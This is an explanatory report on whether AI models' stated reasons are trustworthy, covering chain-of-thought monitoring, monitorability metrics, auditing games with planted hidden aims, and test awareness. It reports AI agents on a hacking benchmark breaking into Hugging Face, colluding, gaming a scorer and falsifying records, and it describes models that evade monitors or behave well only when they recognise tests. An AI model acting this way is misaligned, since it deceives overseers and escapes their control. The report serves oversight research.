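In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) train models both to describe their behaviour accurately and to behave as they describe. In one of their examples, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct says it will not respond to requests that invoke discrimination, then complies when a user asks for an argument that non-Western thinkers should be ignored. Training can relax the stated rule until it predicts compliance, or change the behaviour until the model refuses.

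The model writes its rule without seeing the request and answers the request without seeing the rule. Several copies of the model, each told to adopt a different ethical theory, then judge whether the response complies with the rule, and the training rewards agreement. Changing the explanations raised a separate model's success at predicting refusals from 36% to 92%. Changing the behaviour instead cut the failure rate on HarmBench, a test that uses harmful requests, from 15.0% to 0.5%, without a substantial increase in refusals of harmless requests.

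Training behaviour to match a stated rule comes closest to what Peters describes. Li and colleagues had also proposed it, noting that an explanation may correctly describe how a model should behave even if it is wrong about how the model does behave. But the reviewer rejects the next untested change partly because she remembers what she said, whereas the trained model refuses a request in a conversation where its rule does not appear. The rule and the refusal agree because the same training shaped both, as low pressure produces both a falling barometer and a storm. If later training changed the refusals, the model would have no standing commitment that would restore them, though its developer could notice the mismatch and repeat the procedure.

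So Peters seems to be right about a model that keeps no record of the reasons it has given. His contrast is weaker for a model that can reread its reasons, or one whose developer keeps training it to act in line with them. Even then, consistency doesn't guarantee good conduct. Pres and colleagues point out that a model that refused every prompt containing the word "bomb", and only those, would be easy to predict but not very useful.

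### A learned link or a learned phrase

An instrumentalist counts any of this training as a success if the model's stated reasons predict its behaviour better afterwards, whether the explanation or the behaviour changed. She should still be concerned that training on hints did not help with related questions. A realist also wants to know whether the explanation now depends on whatever produces the behaviour, or whether the model has only learned which words usually go with which prompts.

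Suppose the company trains its author-guesser to explain rejections with "because an outsider seems to have written it". The model might produce this sentence from the internal "outsider" state that causes the rejection, or it might have learned to attach the sentence to any rejected change that has no tests. Both versions would have given the same explanation for every change so far.

Retraining could show whether the model's explanation draws on whatever causes it to reject a change or is only a learned phrase. The company would train the model to judge changes by their tests alone, regardless of who wrote them, and leave its explanations out of the training. The model should then stop mentioning outsiders if its explanation drew on the cause of the rejection, but keep mentioning them, now falsely, if it had only learned a phrase. Retraining might also break a genuine link between the cause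 and the explanation, so a model that kept the old phrase would not prove that the link never existed. The experiment would still show whether anyone can trust the explanation after an update.

A model's self-descriptions may become more accurate after training only because the training made its behaviour more typical, so the improvement alone doesn't show a link between the descriptions and the behaviour. *Strangers to Themselves* corrects for this by comparing the self-descriptions with a forecast based on the average behaviour of other models. Suppose the self-descriptions' accuracy rises from 60% to 75% and the forecast's from 58% to 68%. Ten of the 15 points gained could come from the model becoming more like other models, and the other five may reflect something specific to it.

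A researcher with access to a model's internals can look directly for a link between its explanations and its answers. Guo and colleagues took pairs of questions with the same hint, where removing the hint changed the model's answer to one question but not to the other. They copied activations from one to the other at many places in the network and measured how much each copy changed the model's answer and how much it changed the explanation. In the model trained with the penalty, the two effects had a correlation of 0.89 (1 would be perfect), compared with 0.53 in the model trained without it and 0.20 in the original model. This suggests that the explanations of the model trained with the penalty reuse some of the computation behind its answers.

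However, that test used the model's answer with the hint present, whereas the explanation has to state what the model would answer without it. When Guo and colleagues measured the answer without the hint, they found a clear correlation only when copying in one direction, and they could not explain why.

A model with such a link could still give a false reason. Guo and colleagues leave open whether a model that had learned to deceive would still explain itself accurately, and training that rewards what a trace contains might itself teach a model to conceal things. The models in these experiments had nothing obvious to gain from misreporting which hint they had followed.

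## What monitoring requires of a stated reason

Suppose the company lets its review model act on its own verdicts. The model can now merge code, run the tests and edit the deployment scripts. Nobody has time to read every run, so the company adds a *monitor*, an automated system that reads the model's trace and actions and flags anything suspicious so that staff can block or investigate it.

A monitor has to detect misconduct, which is a narrower job than explaining the model. If the model writes "the checks keep failing, so I'll switch them off to save time", the monitor should notice the plan to switch off the checks and flag the run, whether or not saving time was the real reason. It can ignore a false reason for an honest rejection, or a true one that leaves out most of what influenced the model. Monitoring requires signs of misconduct to appear when misconduct occurs, and rarely otherwise.

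A false reason matters when the real reason is what makes the act misconduct. Rejecting a code change because it has no tests is ordinary work, but rejecting it because an outsider wrote it may be discrimination, and the rejection looks the same in both cases. If a model rejects the change because it guesses that an outsider wrote it, but writes only "because it has no tests", the monitor has nothing to flag.

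### Hits, misses and false alarms

A monitor's *hit rate* is the share of bad runs it flags, and its *false-alarm rate* is the share of good runs it flags. Suppose the review model makes one million runs, 100 of which involve misconduct. Suppose also that the monitor has a hit rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 1%.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad runs | 95 | 5 | 100 |
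| Good runs | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| All runs | 10,094 | 989,906 | 1,000,000 |

Fewer than one flag in 100 is correct, because good runs vastly outnumber bad ones. The monitor still cuts the number of runs that need attention by 99% and misses only five bad ones. Whether that is good enough depends on what happens after a flag. Korbak and colleagues point out that a monitor with many false alarms can still be useful if it is easy to have the model try again. False alarms are a bigger problem when a flag interrupts work. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI halts a flagged process if its staff cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

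A second monitor can help sort the flags. If it had the same error rates as the first and made its mistakes independently, it would pass on about 90 bad runs and 100 good ones. In practice the mistakes would overlap, since a trace with nothing incriminating could get past both monitors. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes a layered system of this kind, which OpenAI announced in October 2026. For much of OpenAI's traffic, probes first read the model's activations and flag anything that might be a problem, which produces some false alarms. An AI reviewer then examines the model's reasoning and tool use, and an investigating agent looks more closely at whatever the reviewer flags.

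OpenAI also takes a random 5% of the activity that passes the first layer and sends it for further review. In the worked example, a 5% sample of the unflagged runs would contain about 49,500 runs, and the chance that it included any of the five bad ones would be less than one in four. Such a sample could show that a monitor was missing many bad acts, but it would usually fail to catch a rare one.

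Average accuracy is a poor measure of usefulness for monitoring. A rule that labels every run good is right 99.99% of the time but catches no bad runs. The monitor is right only 99.0% of the time because of its false alarms. On the normalised gain, which compares an observer's accuracy with and without extra information, the monitor would score about −99 against that rule. Conversely, a stated reason could help people predict a model's ordinary verdicts very well without helping them identify the 100 bad runs.

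A monitor's hit rate is also hard to measure for acts that almost never happen. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a monitor that grades misconduct from 0 to 4, where 4 means the act was part of a broader misaligned plan. So far, only false positives and synthetic tests have triggered that level. OpenAI therefore has no confirmed real cases of the most serious misconduct and has to use staged ones to measure the monitor's hit rate at that level.

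### Traces that inform without being faithful

Korbak and colleagues give two reasons to expect signs of misconduct in a trace. The first is *necessity*, meaning that some tasks are too hard for a model to complete without writing out its reasoning, and the most dangerous acts probably require long planning. The second is *propensity*, meaning that models tend to write out their reasoning even when they don't need to. Models that exploit a flaw in their training or sabotage a task have often written things like "Let's hack" or "Let's sabotage" in their traces. Korbak and colleagues accept that traces are incomplete, but argue that they can still be a valuable extra safeguard.

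METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, tested this idea with a variant of the planted-hint experiments. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) first identifies a flaw in the earlier versions, which assumed that a model had used a clue if it got a question wrong without the clue and right with it. When METR ran Claude Sonnet 3.7 twice on 198 multiple-choice questions without any clue, the model got 52 wrong the first time and answered 16 of those correctly the second time. The earlier experiments could therefore have mistaken a chance change of answer for the use of a clue that the model failed to mention.

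METR therefore collected 199 difficult mathematics problems whose answers were whole numbers, which made lucky guesses unlikely. For each of three models, it kept only the problems that the model had failed in all ten attempts, then supplied a clue. If the model then answered correctly, it had almost certainly used the clue. Some of the 131 clues stated the answer, while others took work, such as counting the characters in a line of Latin and adding 4,002. To find out which clues required written reasoning, METR also asked each model to solve them without writing a reasoning trace.

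METR examined 21,272 runs in which the model could not have used the clue without a reasoning trace. The model plausibly failed both to show its steps and to mention the clue in only three of these runs, and METR was not certain about those three. The models did not reliably meet the stricter standard of acknowledging the clue in the trace, even when the clue was complex.

An invented example from the METR report shows how the two standards differ. A clue reads "answer is 7 + 8 * 2", and the model writes that it dreamed it should multiply 8 by 2, then adds 7. The claim about the dream is false, so the trace fails the strict standard. But its steps lead from the clue to the answer, and a monitor could see that they are unrelated to the original problem.

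METR then had another model, OpenAI's o3, detect when a model had used a clue. Given the problem, the trace and the answer, but not the clue, o3 had a hit rate of 99.3% and a false-alarm rate of 3.8%. Its hit rate was about 99% even for clues that the models could solve immediately, although the models' traces often did not mention those clues. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) likewise argues that a trace may omit a hint without being unfaithful.

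These rates might not carry over to real misconduct. METR told the models to use the clues, which is a contrived proxy for sabotage. The runs with clues also involved problems the model could not solve, while the runs without clues involved problems it could, so the detector may have relied on differences between the two groups other than the use of clues. In the worked example, a false-alarm rate of 3.8% would produce about 38,000 false alarms.

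METR does not expect traces to reveal every kind of misconduct. A model reviewing a résumé may not need to write out any reasoning to consider a protected characteristic, so its trace may show no sign that it did. The author-guesser's bias against outsiders is a bias of this kind.

### Measuring monitorability

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) defines *monitorability* as how reliably monitors can use a model's reasoning and actions to spot mistakes or unsafe behaviour. This definition does not require the model's stated reasons to be complete or true.

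*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) measures two properties that make a trace easier to monitor. *Legibility* is whether the person who wrote the prompt could follow the trace. *Coverage* is whether the trace contains all the reasoning that person would need to reach the same answer. Another model rates each property from 0 to 4. Gibberish gets 0 for legibility. A row of filler words gets 0 for coverage, and a complete mathematical proof gets 4.

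Emmons and colleagues rated traces only from difficult problems that the models had solved, because the trace may be a rationalisation on an easy problem, and the model may have been confused on one it failed. Across the five models tested, legibility ranged from 97.3% of the maximum score (Qwen3 235B) to 99.9% (Gemini 2.5 Flash), and coverage from 95.3% (Qwen3 235B) to 99.4% (Gemini 2.5 Pro). To check the ratings, the researchers damaged good traces, for example by encoding the text or deleting an important step, and the scores fell as they should.

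A trace can score well on both properties and still give a false reason. If a model copied its answer from a leaked key and then wrote a textbook proof, the trace would score perfectly on both, but a monitor looking for cheating would find no evidence of it. Emmons and colleagues say they are not measuring faithfulness, and they offer the scores as an early warning that traces are becoming unreadable or leaving out steps. The scores are better suited to that purpose than to estimating a monitor's hit rate.

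A set of tests that Guan and colleagues at OpenAI published in December 2025 measures the monitor's success more directly. One model performs a task, a second model answers a question about what the first one did, and the researchers compare its reply with the known answer. OpenAI describes three kinds of test:

- In an *intervention* test, researchers change something in the prompt, such as adding a hint, and the monitor judges whether this influenced the answer.
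- In a *process* test, the task has only a few valid solutions, such as a problem that requires certain theorems, and the monitor identifies the steps that the model took.
- In an *outcome-property* test, the monitor predicts something about the result, such as whether a coding agent cheated.

The comparison is between monitors that see only the trace, monitors that see only the actions and final output, and monitors that see everything. Monitors that could read the trace did much better than those limited to actions, and longer traces generally made monitoring easier.

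*The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026), which uses six of these tests, scores predictions about outcomes with the *g-mean*, the measure that Hase and Potts used to score traces. OpenAI reports its square:

g-mean² = hit rate × (1 − false-alarm rate)

The monitor in the worked example scores 0.95 × 0.99, or about 0.94, and the rule that calls every run good scores zero. Good runs do not dominate this measure as they do average accuracy. But the measure ignores how common misconduct is, so it is not enough to determine how many flags will be false. If 100,000 of the million runs were bad, the monitor would still score 0.94, but about 91% of its flags would be correct instead of less than 1%.

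A further complication for intervention tests is that a hint may not cause every success that follows it. If a model completes a task in 40% of runs without a hint and 80% with one, at least half of its successes with the hint must depend on the hint. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) divides the share of successes that a monitor attributes to the hint by this minimum share, and caps the score at 1. A monitor that attributed 40% of the successes to the hint would score 0.8. This avoids penalising a monitor for successes that the hint may not have caused. But like a simple count of how often a model mentions a hint, the measure needs an accompanying false-alarm rate.

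### What keeps the sign in the trace

An instrumentalist may be content with these measures, because monitoring requires a sign that predicts misconduct, and the tests estimate how well it does so. A realist will reply that the sign is dependable only as long as whatever puts it in the trace persists. Similarly, natural gas is odorless, and people smell leaks at home because suppliers add an odor. If a supplier stopped adding it, people could no longer rely on smell to detect leaks, however well that had worked before.

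A model's written reasoning may reveal misconduct because the model needs to write the reasoning out (necessity) or because it tends to (propensity). If a monitor relies on necessity, its users assume that the model could not carry out a certain kind of misconduct without written reasoning, and that a reader could understand that reasoning. If it relies on propensity, they assume that the model will keep its habit of writing the reasoning out, though further training might remove that habit without making the model any less able to misbehave.

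Both assumptions are causal claims about the model, but much weaker than the claim that all its stated reasons are true. The review model might misstate why it rejected most changes and still be unable to plan a theft of its own weights without writing the plan down. Korbak and colleagues warn that even when a hard task forces some reasoning into the trace, the incriminating part may be left out. For example, a model might need to work out in writing how a script operates, but not need to write down its reason for changing the script.

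Researchers can test necessity by preventing a model from writing a trace and seeing what it can still do, as METR did with its clues. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) argues that developers need such tests for dangerous capabilities before they can use a model's traces to argue that it is safe. An instrumentalist can use the same tests, since they also predict behaviour. But she can't rely on the monitor's past record alone, because it contains hardly any cases of the rarest misconduct.

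### A model that writes less down

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On the suite by Guan and colleagues, monitors that read only the traces did worse on Astra than on Sol at most trace lengths, though the gap narrowed as the traces got longer. Monitors that saw everything also generally did worse on Astra, while those that saw only actions and final outputs did better.

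Most of the decline came from shorter traces, which more often left out the evidence the monitor needed. Some were empty or nearly so. OpenAI attributes the shorter traces to its models having less tendency and less need to put reasoning into words. When the company prevented its models from writing a trace, Astra completed far more tasks than earlier models. Tests by the UK AI Security Institute suggest that the length of task Astra can manage without a trace may have grown about tenfold. Both causes that Korbak and colleagues identified had therefore weakened.

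Even when the traces were equally long, Astra was harder to monitor on a few tests. In one test of health questions, a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the trace gave a reason that seemed independent of the opinion. Here a false reason did make the monitor miss some cases. But Astra acknowledged the opinion in its final answers more often than Sol did, so a monitor that read only the answers did better on Astra than on Sol. A monitor that read only the traces would have missed this evidence.

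In another test, a coding task tempted the models to work around a constraint. Sol's explanations tended to state that it was bypassing the constraint, while Astra's often described the same kind of workaround as an ordinary way of organising code. OpenAI does not think this was necessarily deliberate concealment. A more plausible reason can cause a monitor to catch fewer workarounds even if the model does not intend to deceive.

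Lower monitorability also makes a drop in flags weaker evidence of better behavior. OpenAI had both models redo the final step of 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff, with simulated tools. Its monitor flagged 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's at severity 3, which covers acts such as deleting cloud data without approval. Astra may have behaved better, but a monitor whose hit rate fell from 90% to 45% would also produce about half as many flags for the same conduct. At least part of the improvement is probably real, because most of the acts OpenAI lists at this level are visible without the trace, and monitors that saw only actions did better on Astra.

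OpenAI reports that Astra sometimes evaded monitors when instructed to, but found no sign that Astra could conceal reasoning that a task required it to write. Monitors may therefore still be dependable for misconduct that requires long written reasoning.

OpenAI also measures *controllability*, how often a model can follow instructions about its own trace, such as avoiding a particular word. A low score is reassuring because a model that can't shape its trace on request probably can't disguise it either. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports that in March 2026 GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 0.3% on traces of 10,000 characters. On shorter traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 Thinking later scored 1.7%, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%.

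The March study also found that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its results, made traces much less controllable. In Astra, controllability rose during that training. OpenAI is still investigating why, though it is fairly confident that it did not reward the traces directly to any significant extent. The increase accompanied Astra's greater ability to work without a trace. Extrapolating from the earlier pattern without knowing its cause would have led to the wrong prediction for Astra.

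A model's design could also remove the need for written reasoning. *Looped* transformers pass activations through the same layers several times, which allows more computation before the model writes anything. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI used this technique in Astra. Several safety experts were alarmed, mainly because other companies might take it far enough to make a model's reasoning steps completely opaque to people. OpenAI says it is quite confident that changes in architecture do not explain Astra's higher controllability.

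### Keeping traces away from graders

Developers can also weaken the sign by basing training rewards on what the trace contains, since a model may learn to leave out incriminating thoughts while it continues to misbehave. For this reason, OpenAI has a policy against grading traces when it trains reasoning models, according to its *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*, but it accidentally did so for several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. Its analyses found no clear loss of monitorability, but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, by the outside safety group Redwood Research, mostly agrees with the analysis.

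OpenAI's policy depends on the causal claim that traces are informative partly because nobody has rewarded the model for making them look good. A good predictive record would not by itself justify the policy. If training taught the review model to write only innocent-looking traces, they would still fit its conduct on the 999,900 good runs and would mislead only on the 100 bad ones.

The policy conflicts with some attempts to improve stated reasons. Hase and Potts's simulator training, for example, grades traces. Such training might make the traces more informative, or it might teach the model to satisfy the simulator. Korbak and colleagues suggest that a developer might supervise traces if doing so dramatically improved the model's conduct and reduced monitorability only slightly. OpenAI says it is looking for training methods that encourage monitorability without rewarding concealment.

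In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including Apollo Research. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a post by the blogger thezvi, reports that Apollo will assess whether models have tried to subvert safeguards during internal use, and whether the reasoning behind any such attempt would be detectable. If the models have made no attempt, Apollo will need evidence about what would make the reasoning behind one appear in a trace, but it will not need to show that the models' stated reasons for their ordinary work are true.

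## What auditing, incident investigation and repair require

A monitor only has to catch misconduct while it happens, but an auditor has to judge, usually before release, what a model would do in situations nobody has observed. The auditor therefore needs to know why the model behaves well, not only whether it does. After an incident, investigators ask what the model was trying to achieve, and engineers ask what to change to prevent a recurrence.

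### Good behaviour or a recognised test

Suppose the company audits its review model before letting it edit the deployment scripts. Staff stage 200 situations in which a check keeps failing and the model could get its work through by switching the check off. It leaves the check on every time and writes "because the check protects users". The model may be disposed to leave checks alone, or it may have recognised each situation as a test and would have switched the check off if it had taken the situation to be real. Both explanations predict that it would leave the check on in all 200 situations.

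Bayes' rule shows how little the tests then reveal:

odds after the tests = odds before the tests × P(results | leaves checks alone) / P(results | recognises tests)

Both probabilities are 1, so running more tests of this kind doesn't change the odds. An instrumentalist can still distinguish the two explanations, because they predict different behaviour in real use. But she has no observations of that behaviour yet, and an audit that waited for them would come too late.

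Anthropic faced this problem with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which sometimes told its testers that it thought they were testing it. Particle News' *Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 Often Spots Its Own Tests, Raising Evaluation Questions* reports such responses in roughly 13% of automated test transcripts. Fortune (2025) reports that Apollo Research, which also tested the model, could not rule out that this awareness partly explained the model's low rate of deception. Counting the remarks doesn't settle whether it did, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, or mention a suspicion that has no effect on what it does.

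Anthropic's researchers therefore intervened on the model's activations. According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, features for concepts such as "fake or suspicious content" had grown stronger during training and activated when the model read emails designed to trick it into blackmail. The researchers suppressed these features by steering. *Tim Hua's Shortform* adds that they also steered with pairs of statements, one presenting a scenario as fictional and the other as real. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* reports the effects separately for *honeypots*, which stage an opportunity to misbehave, and for longer, multi-turn audits. Under steering, the model remarked on tests much less often, and in some cases it misbehaved more.

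One would expect that increase if the model had behaved well partly because it recognised the test, and good results alone could not have revealed this. But the features are broad, so a model that no longer registers suspicious content may also miss signs that a request is harmful. It could then do harm without believing that it is unobserved. Two comparisons help to separate these explanations: steering equally strongly in unrelated directions, as Cox and colleagues did, and checking that the steered model still notices ordinary fraud. Where steering made no difference, the good behaviour may have had another cause, or a backup mechanism may have preserved it.

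Behaviour alone also provides evidence. In *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, the blogger Zvi points out that in some parts of the evaluation the model had no way to know it was being tested, because it could easily face an identical situation in real use. Its conduct improved there too, so he doubts that recognising tests is the main reason for the improvement, though he thinks it had some effect in many places.

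In a passage that the blogger Simon Willison quotes, Anthropic declined to publish Claude Haiku 4.5's full results from scenarios that invite the model to commit blackmail, attempt murder or frame someone for a crime. The model had often said that it recognised the scenarios. Because the suite consisted of many variants of three basic scenarios, Anthropic expected that the model also recognised the rest without saying so.

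In its assessment of Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model comments on tests significantly more than earlier models did, and that its internal states largely distinguish tests from real use. So far this has had only modest effects on its behaviour. Sonnet 5 may register the difference without acting on it much, just as the length-checker's test unit carried information that never affected the checker's verdict. Later training could lead the model to act on the difference more, without changing anything it writes.

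### Looking for an aim that somebody planted

*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) notes that the truth about naturally occurring misbehaviour is often unknown, so researchers can't always check whether an audit of it is correct. They therefore run *auditing games*, in which they plant the behaviour themselves and so know the right answer. They call the altered model a *model organism*.

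*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes an early game by Marks and colleagues in which four teams tried to find a model's hidden aim, and three succeeded. The model aimed to exploit the scoring it had received in training, and Marks and colleagues had also trained it to conceal this. Four teams are too few for a reliable success rate, and people who have learned the answer cannot play again, so Sheshadri and colleagues built a version in which the auditor is a language model.

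Researchers trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B to show one of 14 behaviours each, such as flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or inventing citations about AI safety. They taught each behaviour through either example conversations or documents describing it, then used one of two methods to train the model not to confess. This gave 56 target models (14 × 2 × 2). An investigator agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned a target and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if any guess was right, and each combination of target and tool had 16 runs.

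| What the investigator could use besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | 35.5% |
| A helper model that writes passages for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| A helper model that gets the target to write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| A helper model that writes openings for the target's answers | 51.6% |
| Summaries and transcripts from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
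| Steering the target towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools only change the target model's input and don't need access to its activations. Tools that work on the internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the targets that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by three or four percentage points on those with the stronger training against confession. Steering towards honesty did particularly badly because the steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, which sent the investigator after false leads.

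One planted behaviour was to give researchers at Anthropic only positive feedback while treating everyone else normally. The investigator rarely found it through chat, and no internal tool helped. When a helper model got the target to write the user's messages, the target invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator then compared how the target treated people from different companies, and found the favouritism in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another. The investigator never relied on the target's own account of its reasons.

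These results favour the instrumentalist, but the rules of the game also favour her. The investigator wins by correctly describing a behaviour, whatever produces it inside the model. The investigator also gets ten guesses, which makes the task easier than a real audit, where nobody can tell the auditor which of her ten suspicions is correct. Sheshadri and colleagues also cite a game by Taylor and colleagues in which prompts and answers alone were not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed.

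### Whether planted cases resemble natural ones

Planting a behaviour may leave traces that a natural one would not. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) compared 33 altered models with the originals by averaging the differences in their activations on the first five tokens of random web text, unrelated to the planted behaviour. For a model that had learned false facts about baking, the difference translated into words like "culinary". An investigating agent with access to these traces identified the details of the training more than 30 times as well as agents that could only chat with the model. The traces mostly disappeared when the researchers mixed unrelated text into the training.

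*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the way a quirk is planted in a model affects how easily it can be found. The researchers gave small models one of three harmless quirks, such as mentioning submarines whenever a conversation turned to military matters, and used seven training methods for each. They adjusted the training so that each method produced the quirk about equally often. The same tools for examining a model's internals still did well on some versions and poorly on others. Mixing the quirk into the model's original training data, which is closer to how a natural quirk might arise, often made it harder to find. It was generally even harder to find in models that had learned it by imitating another model's answers.

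Planted cases are not always easier to audit. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that careless training can also hide a behaviour by damaging the model. Some altered models had learned to answer only "yes" or "no", so one gave no reason when an auditor asked why it had recommended buying a car. Across 19 of the models from the *Lottery* study, those that had kept more of their general knowledge tended to be easier to read with a simple tool that translates activations into words (correlation 0.76). An undamaged natural model might therefore be easier to audit than a planted one in some respects and harder in others.

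Wang and colleagues also planted biases that a medical model might plausibly pick up, such as diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis because the patient is a woman. They checked each bias on pairs of cases that differed only in the patient's sex, age or race, so they knew the reason for the diagnosis before any auditor looked. This gives better ground truth than counting how often the diagnosis appears, though the biases are still artificial. Success rates from auditing games can rank tools on the same targets, but a tool that finds 58% of planted behaviours could find a much larger or smaller share of natural ones.

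### Why the agents broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, during a test of their hacking skills, agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, asks each agent to exploit a particular flaw in a program and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it succeeded. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake. Agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

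The obvious motive for the agents' break-in at Hugging Face was to steal the solutions, and The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* repeats that account from OpenAI's first report. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes instead that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. The break-in alone can't show which motive they had, since Hugging Face might hold records of other runs that contained both solutions and clues about scoring.

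Three investigators from METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining more than 70,000 of the agents' messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts, including the reasoning traces. Within hours of setting up their message board, the agents could produce the correct flag for any task, so they had little need of an answer key. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that the scorer would check how they got the flag and disqualify anyone who had not used the intended flaw. One agent that coordinated much of the work gave out hundreds of assignments, most of which were meant to make a cheat look legitimate. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, told Axios (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, 2026) that the agents kept coordinating after they had found the answers and turned to the scoring system.

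METR's conclusion would have been less plausible if the agents had stopped once they could produce the flags, joined the attack mostly when they couldn't produce one, or searched the stolen material for solutions and ignored anything about scoring. Activity fell after the break-in yielded nothing useful about the scorer, as METR's account would predict, but this is weak evidence because many of the agents' runs ended at about the same time.

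The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI had not switched on any check of how they obtained the flag, and they could have cheated successfully with what they had. Their false belief still explains the attack. An investigator who looked only at how the scorer really worked would have found no reason for it.

METR's conclusion describes the group's project, but an individual agent's reason for joining may have been different. Of 533 agents active on the board before the attack, more than 90% soon took part. In their traces, they acknowledged that the attack was outside their task and unethical. They joined because they thought it would help the others' research into cheating, and because they were generally inclined to help their "peers". For an instrumentalist, "they wanted to understand the scorer" may be the best short description of tens of thousands of messages. A realist would want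 to know whether each agent was pursuing a passing score or going along with the group.

All this relies heavily on reasoning traces, which can misstate reasons. In this case, though, the stated reasons may have been more reliable than the record of what the agents did. At least a fifth of the agents showed clear interest in falsifying that record, and about 7% of the transcripts contained small falsifications. Yet the agents showed no interest in disguising their reasoning, and openly discussed in their traces how to fool the scorer. METR suspects they were unconcerned about anyone reading their traces because OpenAI does not train on traces.

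The best test would have been for OpenAI to edit the agents' input, rerunning them with a truthful note that the scorer looked only at the flag. If METR is right, most would have submitted their flags and left Hugging Face alone. But METR could not query the main model involved, because OpenAI had cut off access to it after the incident. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, the LessWrong forum version of the report, complains that the investigators seem to have had no chance to remove one factor at a time and see what changed. METR also had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable. The record supports METR's conclusion well, but nobody has tested it by changing the supposed cause.

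### One incident, several repairs

Knowing what the agents wanted does not tell OpenAI what to change. How the behaviour arose in training, and how to correct it, lay outside METR's investigation. At least two diagnoses fit what happened in July:

| Diagnosis | Prediction for the July test | Prediction for a test with only solvable tasks | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training taught the model to pursue a high score by any means | Widespread cheating | Cheating wherever it is easier than solving the task | Change what training rewards |
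| Impossible tasks provoked the cheating | Widespread cheating | Little or no cheating | Remove the impossible tasks |

One of the LessWrong commenters favours the second diagnosis and argues for retiring ExploitGym, citing an estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs are impossible to exploit in the intended way. METR's report gives this diagnosis some support, since the agents that first looked for a way to cheat usually had impossible tasks. But METR also mentions OpenAI's disclosure that agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May, which suggests that the problem is older than this test. Agents may also have learned the habit in training and fallen back on it when given impossible tasks.

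A mistaken repair could hide the problem without fixing it. If training caused the cheating and OpenAI only retires the benchmark, the cheating will disappear from its test results, but the model will still tend to cheat and may next do so on a customer's scorer.

A third possible repair is to tell the agents how the scorer works. This follows from METR's finding and might well have prevented the break-in. But the agents would then have submitted flags they had obtained by cheating, and the test would have rewarded them. METR's explanation of the attack may be true and still be a poor guide to repair, because it doesn't explain why the agents wanted to cheat. According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to investigate both the motives behind serious incidents and how training and deployment produced those motives.

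An engineer can sometimes fix a habit without knowing its cause. If she has the budget to try both repairs on copies of the model and test each copy widely, she can keep whichever works. But each attempt at retraining a frontier model is expensive, and she would be relying on the tests to show that the habit had gone. A model that had learned to recognise tests could pass them and still have the habit.

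### What a safety case would have to show

A *safety case* is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe to use in a given context. The practice comes from safety-critical industries (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it would delay its largest planned reinforcement-learning run until it had more evidence of alignment, meaning that the model acts as its developers intend. In November, OpenAI reported that it had introduced safety cases and required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training.

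What a safety argument has to show about a model's reasons depends on what the argument claims. Suppose a developer argues that a model cannot do harm during training because its sandbox has no connection to the internet. If the sandbox is in fact disconnected, the argument holds whatever the model is trying to do. If the developer argues instead that monitors would catch any attempt to get out, the developer needs a reliable sign of such attempts and an estimate of how many the monitors would miss.

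The model's reasons matter once the developer claims that the model would not make the attempt. The evidence will mostly be good behaviour in tests, and the developer has to argue that this behaviour will continue outside them. That argument fails if the model behaved well because it recognised the tests. A safety case for training is harder to make because it concerns a model that does not exist yet. Training will change the weights, so the developer has to show that whatever produces the good behaviour now will survive the change. OpenAI's smaller training runs can provide some evidence of this, but a trend can reverse at larger scale, as the trend in the controllability of traces did with Astra.

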